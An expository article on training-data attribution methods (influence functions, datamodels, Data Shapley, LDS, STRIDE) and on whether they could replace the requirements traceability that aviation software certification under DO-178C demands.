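# Training-data attribution as a way of tracing model behavior to its inputs

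## What it means to trace a model's behavior to its training data

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each piece of a machine-learning model's training data contributed to something the model does. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) dates the current wave of work to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, which turned influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, into a practical method for neural networks. Developers use attribution to choose training data, look for mislabeled or poisoned examples, and find out where a language model learned a false claim.

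Attribution could also support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might, for example, cite attribution results as evidence that a dangerous behavior came from one batch of data and would not have appeared without that batch.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training program starts the parameters at random values, then adjusts them so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text.

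To adjust the model's parameters, the training program needs a score for how badly the model did on an example, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.5 after "Paris is the capital of", the loss on that token is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6.

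The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the exercise with the next batch of examples. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, one step is

new parameters = old parameters − η × (sum of the gradients of the examples in the batch)

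where η, the learning rate, is a small number.

Training makes a model's behavior hard to trace because each step adds the contributions of a whole batch of examples to the same parameters, so no parameter can be assigned to a single document. An example's gradient also depends on the current parameters, which depend on every earlier example. Even a complete log of the updates wouldn't show what the model would have become without one of the examples.

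### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a research model of 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

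Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on a different and much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Even a few thousand well-chosen examples can change how a model answers almost everything.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a grader (a person, a program or a second model) gives it a reward, and training makes responses that scored well more likely. The developer supplies tasks and a scoring rule but no example answers, so the model's own responses serve as the training examples.

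The cause of a behavior in this last stage can be a scoring rule rather than a document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a scoring rule used in training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

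### Why look in the data

In an ordinary program, someone wrote the code behind each behavior. If a booking system rejects 29 February, an engineer can find the line responsible and, with luck, the written requirement behind it. Certifiers of safety-critical software insist on that link between code and requirement. The developers of a language model also specify a lot, including the architecture, the mix of data, the learning rate and the rewards, but nobody wrote a line that produces a given answer to a given question. The optimizer set the parameters that produce the answer, without recording an explanation of them.

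Training data is the obvious place to look for the causes of a model's behavior because so much of the rest is generic. The same training code run on French text produces a model of French. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) lists bad behaviors that earlier researchers had traced to training data, including networks that memorized private records and models that acquired a targeted vulnerability from a few poisoned examples. These cases are easy to trace because a memorized record matches its source word for word and a few poisoned examples cause the whole effect. Most behavior has no such easily identified source, and the data is never the only cause. The random starting values, the order of the examples and the reward also affect what the model does.

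### Three things that people call tracing

A wrong date shows how much depends on what "tracing" means. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Suppose someone wants to trace "15 June" to its source.

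They might mean **provenance**, the records of where the training data came from. Good records would list each page in the corpus, the site that published it, the date of collection, the license and the filters the developer applied. An investigator could use them to establish whether the corpus contained any page about Kalai, but not whether that page had anything to do with the answer.

They might instead mean **resemblance**, and search for a text that gives Kalai's birthday as 15 June. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call such a source corroborative, because its content supports the output. Under their definition, the source need not come from the training data, and the same texts would corroborate the answer whichever model gave it. So resemblance alone cannot explain why a particular model gave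 the answer.

The remaining sense is **causal contribution**, which Worledge and colleagues call contributive. A training document contributed to "15 June" if a model trained without it would have behaved differently on that question. Training-data attribution aims to identify this kind of contribution.

For the birthday, the three could easily differ. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model will produce errors like this one even if every sentence in its training data is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has barely seen. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They add that later training does not fix the problem, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. If they are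 right, the causes of "15 June" might include thousands of pages that correctly state other people's birthdays, plus a grading scheme that favored guessing. Provenance records could confirm the source of every one of those pages, and a search for the false date would find nothing, even though the pages had helped cause the error.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched pretraining corpora for false statements made by several models, to see how often they had a matching text. Invented software package names often did. Of the 29 that Llama-3-70B made up, 21 occur in C4, in some cases as the name of something other than a package. When models invented meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. When models got a US senator's education wrong, the corpus commonly contained the correct fact. These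 counts are rough because C4 stood in for the Llama models' undisclosed training data. A match also shows only that a text was available, and Ravichander and colleagues leave the question of whether it caused the false statement to future work.

Chang and colleagues tested more directly whether the passages that resemble a fact are the ones that influence a model's answer. For about 5,400 facts, they retrieved passages from C4 with BM25, a standard text-search ranking based on shared words, and with TrackStar, their own method, which compares the gradient of a passage with the gradient of the answer. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5% of facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's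 passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by only 0.83%, even though BM25 found the stated fact more often. One extra step at the end of training is a weaker test than retraining without the passage, which is the standard in this field, but retraining an 8-billion-parameter model thousands of times is impractical.

The same experiment included 1,592 questions that the model got wrong. For 28.5% of the wrong answers, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, and many of those answers were correct but differed from the answer key. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the key had "comedian". Far more often, the passages matched only in part, such as by sharing a name. When asked what language the word "Présent" is in, the model answered English, and one of the top passages was website boilerplate that repeats "only available in English". That match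 may be noise in the method, or the passage may be a real cause of the answer if the model was falling back on the most common one.

Similarity misleads with images as well. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, cite a comparison in which similarity-based methods chose training images that looked more like the query image than those chosen by a method based on retraining, but were worse at predicting the effect of removing the chosen images.

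### The causal question in symbols

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that makes the causal question exact. Take a pool of n training examples and give each example i a weight w_i, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal, a weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 2 counts it double. The full list of weights is w. Training is then a function A that turns w into a trained model, with everything else about the recipe held inside A. The query is the behavior under investigation, expressed as a number computed from the model, such as its loss on the answer "15 June". Write φ for that measurement, and

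f(w) = φ(A(w))

is the value of the query on the model that the weights w would produce. Attribution asks how f changes when w changes. The pool can also hold examples that the developer left out, at weight 0, so the notation covers the effect of adding a missing document as well as that of removing a present one. Nor does an example have to be a document: Deng and colleagues describe work on units from the single token up to the whole domain.

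Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate this with linear regression, and the smallest possible case of it suits a wrong date. Say that three documents date an event, two of them to 1912 and one to 1918. The "model" is a single number, and training picks the number with the smallest weighted squared distance from the three dates, which is their weighted average. Let the query be the model's answer. With all weights at 1, the answer is 1914, a year that appears in none of the documents. (Language models do not average dates like this, but they do combine many examples into one output.)

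| Change to the weights | Answer, f(w) | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1914 | – |
| Remove the 1918 document | 1912 | −2 |
| Remove one 1912 document | 1915 | +1 |
| Remove both 1912 documents | 1918 | +4 |

A search for "1914" finds nothing, but the weights show that the 1918 document pulled the answer upward. The two 1912 documents together shift the answer by 4 years, although their separate effects add up to only 2. Changing a document's weight slightly also gives a different estimate of its effect than removing it. Near the starting point, the answer moves by 4/3 of a year per unit of the 1918 document's weight, which predicts a shift of about 1.3 years if the document is removed, but the actual shift is 2 years.

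Such discrepancies also occur in real models. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing, where they could compute the effects of examples accurately instead of estimating them. The ranking of the most influential examples changed when they measured the classifier's raw score instead of its loss, and again when they reweighted examples instead of removing them. It also depended on how they trained the model after the change. The ranking from a single extra training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from re-optimizing the model after an infinitesimal reweighting. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Someone investigating the birthday has to choose between querying the probability of "15 June" and querying the probability of giving any date when "I don't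 know" was the right response, and the two may well lead to different examples.

Training involves chance, in the starting values and the order of the examples, so the same weights can produce different models and f(w) is not a single number. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most methods therefore predict the average over many possible training runs, and that no method can attribute the variation around that average to the data. They propose instead to fix every source of randomness and ask about one specific model. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next model can work with the average, but an investigator trying to explain why a deployed model gave a wrong date needs the answer for that model.

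## The traceability that certified software must show

Aviation regulators have to judge the specific version of a program that will fly, and they expect its developer to show why each part of it is there. Developers do this with requirements traceability, which means recording links between requirements, design, code and tests that a reviewer can follow in both directions. The rules are in DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011.

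### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test

The chain begins with what the aircraft needs. The developer uses those needs to write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into object code, the instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. Testers check the object code against both levels of requirement.

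As a made-up example, take a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-4 | Warn the crew if the aircraft is close to the ground and its landing gear is not locked down. |
| High-level requirement HLR-12 | Sound the gear horn when the height is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. |
| Low-level requirement LLR-12.1 | The function gear_horn returns true if height_ft is below 500 and gear_locked is false. Otherwise it returns false. |
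| Source code | The function below |
| Test T1 | 499 feet, gear not locked: horn sounds |
| Test T2 | 500 feet, gear not locked: horn stays silent |
| Test T3 | 499 feet, gear locked: horn stays silent |

```
1  // LLR-12.1
2  bool gear_horn(int height_ft, bool gear_locked) {
3      if (height_ft == 0) return false;
4      return height_ft < 500 && !gear_locked;
5  }
```

Line 1 is the trace. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a trace from code to a requirement is typically just a comment like this one, which an engineer adds by hand.

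To trace forward, a reviewer starts at SYS-4, follows the links to HLR-12 and LLR-12.1 beneath it, then to the function labeled LLR-12.1, and finally to the three tests, which all pass. If no function had that label, somebody would probably have forgotten to write the code. Forward links show that the developer has implemented and tested every requirement.

To trace backward, a reviewer picks a line of code and looks for the requirement behind it. The number 500 in line 4 traces to LLR-12.1, then to HLR-12, and finally to SYS-4. Line 3 traces to no requirement. It silences the horn at a height of exactly zero, which LLR-12.1 rules out. A programmer may have added it to stop the horn from sounding in the hangar. In flight, an altimeter stuck at zero would switch off the warning when the pilots needed it.

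The label on line 1 covers the whole function, so a reviewer who checked only for labels would miss the problem. Aravantinos and Diehl say more generally that it is easy to have traces on paper but harder to make sure they cover everything.

Structural coverage analysis closes that gap by recording which parts of the code execute while the tests run. Here it would show that the "return false" on line 3 never ran, because no test used a height of zero. The developer then has to work out whether the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. To keep line 3, the developer would have to write a derived requirement for it, meaning one that doesn't trace to a higher-level requirement, and send it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, who would probably ask about the altimeter.

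How much of this a developer has to do depends on how much harm a failure could cause. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, go through the objectives level by level. The duties that matter most for traceability grow like this:

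| Duty | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace high-level requirements to system requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test object code against high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meet objectives for low-level requirements and source code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test object code against low-level requirements | No | Yes | Yes, independently | Yes, independently |
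| Measure structural coverage | No | Every statement runs | Every decision also goes both ways | Each condition also changes the outcome by itself |

"Independently" means that someone other than the author does the checking. Level A requires the strictest kind of coverage, called modified condition/decision coverage. The three tests achieve it for line 4 because changing only the height silences the horn (T1 against T2), and so does changing only the gear (T1 against T3). Even statement coverage, the weakest kind, would expose line 3. Level D doesn't require any coverage measurement, so the exception could end up in a flying aircraft.

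### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

A neural network that looks at camera images and reports debris on a runway, one of the uses that Dmitriev and colleagues list, is harder to specify than the horn. The high-level requirement, to report any object above a certain size, is easy to write, but the low-level requirement is not. Aravantinos and Diehl think this is because engineers turn to networks for tasks that they have failed to break into steps precise enough to program.

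Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the training program's inputs, which are the training data, the architecture, and the "learning configuration", their term for every other setting that affects training. They replace the source code with the learned parameters and a short handwritten program that runs the network.

The backward link fails at the parameters. The 500 in the horn's code traces to a requirement, but a parameter value of 0.0137 doesn't, because the optimizer chose it. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for a learned model. They assume, without testing it, that nobody can match parameter values to specific functions, but the industry largely shares that assumption. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on their draft standard for machine learning in aviation,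 lists it as industry consensus that the low-level design the machine produces does not trace directly to functional needs.

A different problem with structural coverage is that a developer can achieve it and learn nothing. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and it runs much the same instructions for every image. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that one random input executed 100% of the code. If training produced a counterpart to line 3, such as a tendency to ignore debris on wet runways, every line would still run during testing and the coverage report would not reveal the tendency.

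DO-178C treats configuration data separately from code, and a developer might try to classify a network's parameters as configuration data. The standard would then expect the developer to verify all the behavior that results from the data. That is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to certify a trained network, but only at Level D. Engineers would train the network while designing the wider system, before the software process begins. The trained network would then enter the software process as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers would write the code. A supplement to DO-178C that covers designs in the form of executable models provides a precedent for this. At Levels A to C, the network would have to meet the objectives for low-level requirements, including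 traceability, and it can't. Those objectives don't apply at Level D. The developer would test the finished program against ordinary written requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues argue that every remaining objective is achievable.

Their reading of the rules seems sound, but it exempts Level D software from the tracing problem rather than solving it. Regulators ask for less at Level D because a failure does less harm, even though the parameters are just as hard to trace.

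### Linking requirements to training data

Aravantinos and Diehl instead propose linking requirements to the training data through a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts. If the requirement is to recognize obstacles in urban areas, the parts might include one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. A direct link would achieve little, because every picture would trace to the same sentence and none would have its own justification. A part with no pictures indicates a gap in the data, while a part with too many is probably too broad to be useful.

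SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the three anonymous reviews at the end of it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. (Of the others, one thought the ideas worth discussing and one found them immature.)

The objection is correct but incomplete. Linking a folder of roundabout pictures to the requirement establishes provenance, because it shows that the developer supplied relevant data, but the network may have learned nothing from the pictures. The comment on line 1 gives no confidence in the horn either. That confidence comes from the tests and from a reviewer being able to read line 4 and see that it does what LLR-12.1 describes. A network has tests too, but it has no equivalent of line 4 for a reviewer to read. The reviewer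 still lacks evidence that the roundabout pictures changed how the network behaves at roundabouts, which is a question about causal contribution.

Aravantinos and Diehl considered one causal link between data and model, tracing each parameter to the examples that influenced it most, but dismissed it as irrelevant in practice because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron. Training-data attribution avoids that difficulty because it traces a query, which a reviewer can understand. Their more general worry still applies. A reviewer may understand both the query and the training example without seeing why they are connected, as with the website boilerplate that turned up as a source for a question about the word "Présent".

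Aravantinos and Diehl would trace the engineers' decisions about the architecture and the learning configuration. Engineers mostly arrive at these by trial and error, so each new version of the network would link to the previous one and to a score that shows an improvement. The reviewer who objected to the domain coverage model called this an excellent combination of design and testing traceability. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer can evade the requirement by handing in the last version and claiming that it was the first attempt. Even an honest record would only explain why the engineers preferred one network to another, not why the chosen network misses debris on a wet runway.

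Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) ran into the same problem while writing safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They drafted arguments that an autonomous system with learned components is safe, and listed defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports a claim. One defeater is that requirements may be difficult to trace in learned components. They explain that a developer can trace a requirement to training data, learning settings and even test cases, but typically not to the part of the model that handles it. The developer can therefore show that single examples are covered, but not that the requirement holds in general.

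They suggest adding more tests linked to the requirement and rewriting the requirement to state clearly which cases the system can and cannot detect. They also suggest grouping rare cases in the data by hazard, so that a reviewer can at least find them. They think these measures may reduce the doubt without removing it.

These remedies mostly strengthen the forward direction. They help less with the backward direction because testers derive their tests from the requirements, so the tests tend to cover the behavior that the requirements describe. A hundred more tests of the horn at heights between 1 and 600 feet would not have executed line 3.

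### What aviation's new rules would trace

Aviation's rules for learned software are still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop technical standards for the industry, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its draft standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

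In the version that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025, engineers set system-level requirements that govern the model's performance, data quality and development process. This suggests that a developer would link datasets, training records and test results to those requirements, in place of the missing links between parameters and functions. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under that approach, the developer has to show that the model is accurate enough on suitable data, but not which part of the model produces which behavior.

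The committee has kept the scope narrow, partly because of the uncertainties of a new technology. The draft covers only supervised learning, where people supply the correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The committee has left reinforcement learning to later documents. The draft goes up to Level C, one level above the exemption that Dmitriev and colleagues found. It therefore covers software that would need low-level requirements and statement coverage under DO-178C, but not the two levels where failures are most dangerous.

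The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own regulations. In November 2025 it published a first proposal for a framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had yet to respond to the comments as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also released a third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The new one adds advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.

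A developer who wanted to put a neural network into Level A or Level B software would therefore still have no agreed replacement for the links that DO-178C requires.

### Five tests for a substitute

Any replacement should do what the old chain does. Its links should be complete and correct, repeating the analysis should give the same answer, independent reviewers should be able to check it, and it should detect behavior that nobody intended.

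Traceability has to be complete in both directions. A developer of ordinary software can count the requirements without a test and the lines of code without a requirement, and has to explain them. For a trained model, every requirement would need data and tests behind it, and the sources given for a behavior would have to account for most of that behavior. If the ten most influential documents account for 3% of an effect, the other 97% remains untraced.

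A link is correct if one end depends on the other. To verify that line 4 implements LLR-12.1, a reviewer can read the line, or disable it and check that T1 fails. The equivalent for a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the change.

Traces are easy to repeat with ordinary code, because two reviewers who follow the links in the same archived files will arrive at the same requirement. DO-178C ensures this by requiring developers to control and archive every version. Dmitriev and colleagues see no obstacle to doing the same with training data, though very large datasets may need special attention. A model's archive would also have to hold the learning configuration, including, according to Aravantinos and Diehl, the random seeds and the software and hardware versions. Without those details, a second training run could give different traces.

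Independent checking is practical for certified software because the reviewer gets the requirements, the code and the test results. An outside reviewer of a model would need similar access to the training data and training records, which companies have reasons to refuse. Aravantinos and Diehl warn that even a version history might reveal a supplier's production secrets.

Detecting unintended behavior is probably the hardest of the five. Coverage analysis found line 3 without anyone suspecting it, because the tool listed everything the tests had not executed. A substitute would need a comparable way to list what a model has learned beyond its requirements. Attribution alone does not provide one, because it starts from a query, and someone has to notice or suspect a behavior before choosing the query.

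## Measuring influence by retraining the model

Once someone has chosen a query, the most direct way to find out whether a training example contributed to it is to delete the example, train the model again and see how the query changes. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect:

effect of example i = f(every weight 1) − f(every weight 1 except w_i = 0)

Researchers usually treat the result of retraining as the reference answer because retraining measures the training data's contribution instead of estimating it. Deng and colleagues explain that influence functions, the best-known shortcut, approximate this result.

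Doing this experiment well takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so measuring each image's effect once takes 50,000 retrainings. Deng and colleagues warn that the randomness of training can overwhelm the influence of a single example, so one run per image isn't enough. Averaging over 100 runs per image would take five million retrainings. Even then, an image with near-duplicates in the data would seem unimportant, because the duplicates make up for its absence.

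### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found a way to learn something about every image from every run. They removed half of the images at a time:

1. Draw a random half of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a new network from scratch on that half.
3. Record the query. They used the network's margin on one test image, meaning its raw score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one.
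4. Repeat with a different random half, 300,000 times in all.
5. Fit a function that predicts the margin from the list of images in each half.

The fitted function, or datamodel, is a plain sum:

predicted margin = θ_0 + (sum of θ_i over the images i in the half)

Each θ_i is the attribution score of one image. Each image is in about 150,000 of the runs and absent from the rest, so most of the noise averages out. The fitting procedure minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ × (sum of |θ_i|), which pushes most of the scores to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues added the penalty because they expected one prediction to depend on only some of the training images. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks made less accurate predictions for new subsets than a penalized fit to 10,000.

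The experiment could be this large because the networks were tiny. Each took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 networks a day and finish all 300,000 in about a week. The same networks can be reused for any number of queries, and Ilyas and colleagues fitted a datamodel for every image in CIFAR-10. They also trained 150,000 networks on halves of a satellite-image dataset. Including other subset sizes, they trained about four million networks in total.

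To test the datamodels, the researchers drew new random subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. Predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are to classify. But the relationship also held within each of the three images they plotted separately. This accuracy is surprising for a simple sum that predicts the result of hundreds of training steps.

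In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed images chosen for their apparent importance to one prediction. They chose the images by several methods, removed 10 to 1,280 at a time, and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. They also used datamodels to search for small sets of training images that a correct prediction depended on. For about half of the 300 test images they tried, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the image on average. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best rival method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300.

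Retraining gives strong evidence of causal contribution, but the evidence is about the average network that a training procedure produces, not one deployed model. Retraining also requires far too much compute for large language models.

### Data Shapley values

Training on halves is a choice, and it affects the answer. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal. Data Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted from game theory, avoid the choice by averaging over every size. If V(S) is the score of a model trained on the subset S, and there are n examples, the value of example i is

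φ_i = (1/n) × sum over every S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of subsets without i that are the same size as S)

In other words, take the average gain from adding the example to subsets of each size, then average those averages. (Ghorbani and Zou leave the constant in front open. Setting it to 1/n makes the values add up to the total gain.)

The earlier example, in which two documents date an event to 1912 and one dates it to 1918, shows how this differs from leaving one document out. Suppose a model trained on no documents answers 1900, and let V be the model's answer. Each column gives the average change in V from adding the document to none, one or both of the others.

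| Document | Joins none | Joins one | Joins both | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | +18 | +3 | +2 | +7.7 |
| Each 1912 document | +12 | −1.5 | −1 | +3.2 |

The "joins both" column shows the leave-one-out effect. By that measure, a 1912 document lowers the answer by a year, but its Shapley value is positive because it also helps move the answer away from 1900. The three Shapley values add up to 14 years, the full change from 1900 to the final answer of 1914, while the leave-one-out effects add up to zero.

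This may appeal to a certifier who wants the listed sources to account for all of a behavior. But most of each value comes from the "joins none" column, which depends on the assumed answer of 1900 and on models trained on a single document. Someone investigating a model trained on all three documents has little reason to care about either.

Ghorbani and Zou instead wanted to work out fair payment for people who supply data, such as patients. Their V is usually a model's accuracy. They show that only this formula, up to the constant, meets three conditions: an example that never changes the score gets zero, two interchangeable examples get the same value, and an example's value for a sum of scores is the sum of its values for each score. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) links the method's rapid spread, particularly in healthcare, to this uniqueness. The conditions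 are sensible for dividing money, but they don't show that the formula is the right one for explaining a model's wrong answer.

Computing the values exactly would require retraining the model on every possible subset. Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by adding the examples one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording the gain. They stop when further gains become negligible, then repeat with new orders. In three experiments with deliberately mislabeled data, inspecting the examples with the lowest values first found the mislabeled ones early. Ranking examples by leave-one-out effect worked reasonably well with the simplest model but was little better than random inspection with the other two.

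### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers can also use retraining to grade attribution methods that need less compute. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, for this. It relies on the fact that nearly all attribution methods score each example and treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores. Any such method therefore predicts what would happen if a developer trained on part of the data.

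To compute an attribution method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) for one query, a tester draws random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each and records its output on the query. The tester then adds up the method's scores for the examples in each subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs. It is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed. The method's overall score is its average LDS over many queries.

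In a made-up example, a method gives documents A, B, C and D scores of +3, +1, −1 and −2. The tester trains on four different pairs. The predicted change from the full model is the sum of the missing documents' scores with the sign reversed. (Adding up the scores of the documents that remain gives the same ranking.)

| Documents kept | Predicted change | True change | Predicted rank | True rank |
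|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | +3 | +2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | +1 | +2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | −1 | −0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| C, D | −4 | −1.5 | 4 | 4 |

With m subsets and a rank difference of d for each, the correlation is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

The method is penalized only for swapping the first two pairs, not for predicting a change of −4 where the true change was −1.5. It would still get 0.8 if all its scores were ten times too large. This matters for a safety case, because a claim that a behavior would have disappeared without certain data depends on the size of the effect.

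Park and colleagues estimate the LDS with 100 to 500 retrained models, far fewer than it takes to fit a datamodel. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), even this much retraining takes too much compute for tuning a method in practice. Random variation between training runs can also lower the score of a good method. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) addresses this noise by training several models on each subset and averaging them, while *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a statistical correction for it.

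A more serious weakness for tracing is that the deletions are random. Suppose an investigator suspects that 20 documents caused a behavior and wants to know what the model would do without them. A random half of a large dataset will usually contain about ten of the 20, and the chance that it contains none is roughly one in a million. The LDS therefore mostly tests whether a method can predict the difference between training on, say, nine of the documents and training on eleven. If the behavior persists until nearly all 20 are gone, the test will probably not detect that.

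*Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises a similar objection for image generators. Many relevant images remain after the deletions, and the probability of generating a given class can change sharply once enough relevant images are gone. *Concept-TRAK* proposes checking whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept instead. This takes much less compute, but it measures resemblance rather than causal contribution.

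The brittleness test is closer to what an investigator would do. As *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it, a tester removes the examples that a method ranks highest and counts how many removals it takes to flip the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues' search for small sets of images was one such test. The brittleness test's drawback is that each query needs its own retraining, whereas one set of random subsets can serve them all.

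The LDS also evaluates only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS therefore can't distinguish a datamodel that captures interactions between groups of examples from one that doesn't, if both give the same individual scores.

### STRIDE: imitating the retrained models

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefits of a datamodel without training a model on every subset. They freeze the finished language model and train a small add-on, which they call a steering operator, for each subset. The operator compresses the model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes before its output) at a late layer to 32 numbers and uses these to shift the model's scores for the next token.

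Training pushes each operator to improve the model's predictions on the examples in its own subset and to leave predictions on other text roughly unchanged. A third objective pushes the effects of the different subsets to be additive.

To trace a query, Dagli and colleagues apply the operators one at a time and record how much each changes the loss. Each subset gives one equation, in which the recorded change is roughly the sum of the unknown influences of the subset's examples. Their largest experiment had 1,000 equations for about 11.4 million examples, which would normally be far too few to determine the influences. They can be recovered if nearly all of them are zero, much as a laboratory can find a few infected blood samples by testing mixtures of many samples. Dagli and colleagues estimate that finding 50 influential examples takes roughly 600 subsets. Like datamodels, their method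 fits the scores with a penalty that favors zeros.

It is not yet known whether influence is that concentrated. Dagli and colleagues support the assumption by showing that their scores concentrate on a few examples, but a solver that favors zeros would tend to produce such scores anyway. In their pretraining experiments, the solver typically returned between 50 and 60 examples per query. If thousands of pages about other people's birthdays helped cause a wrong birthday, STRIDE would probably still return a short list.

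Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets and 500 queries for each. STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.158 to 0.179. The strongest competing method was AirRep, which trains a text encoder to predict influence. It scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on a single processor for that model, compared with an estimated 116 for AirRep. On four fine-tuning datasets, each method scored higher on two. AirRep's clearest lead, 0.461 to 0.400, was on a dataset where the test used only five subsets.

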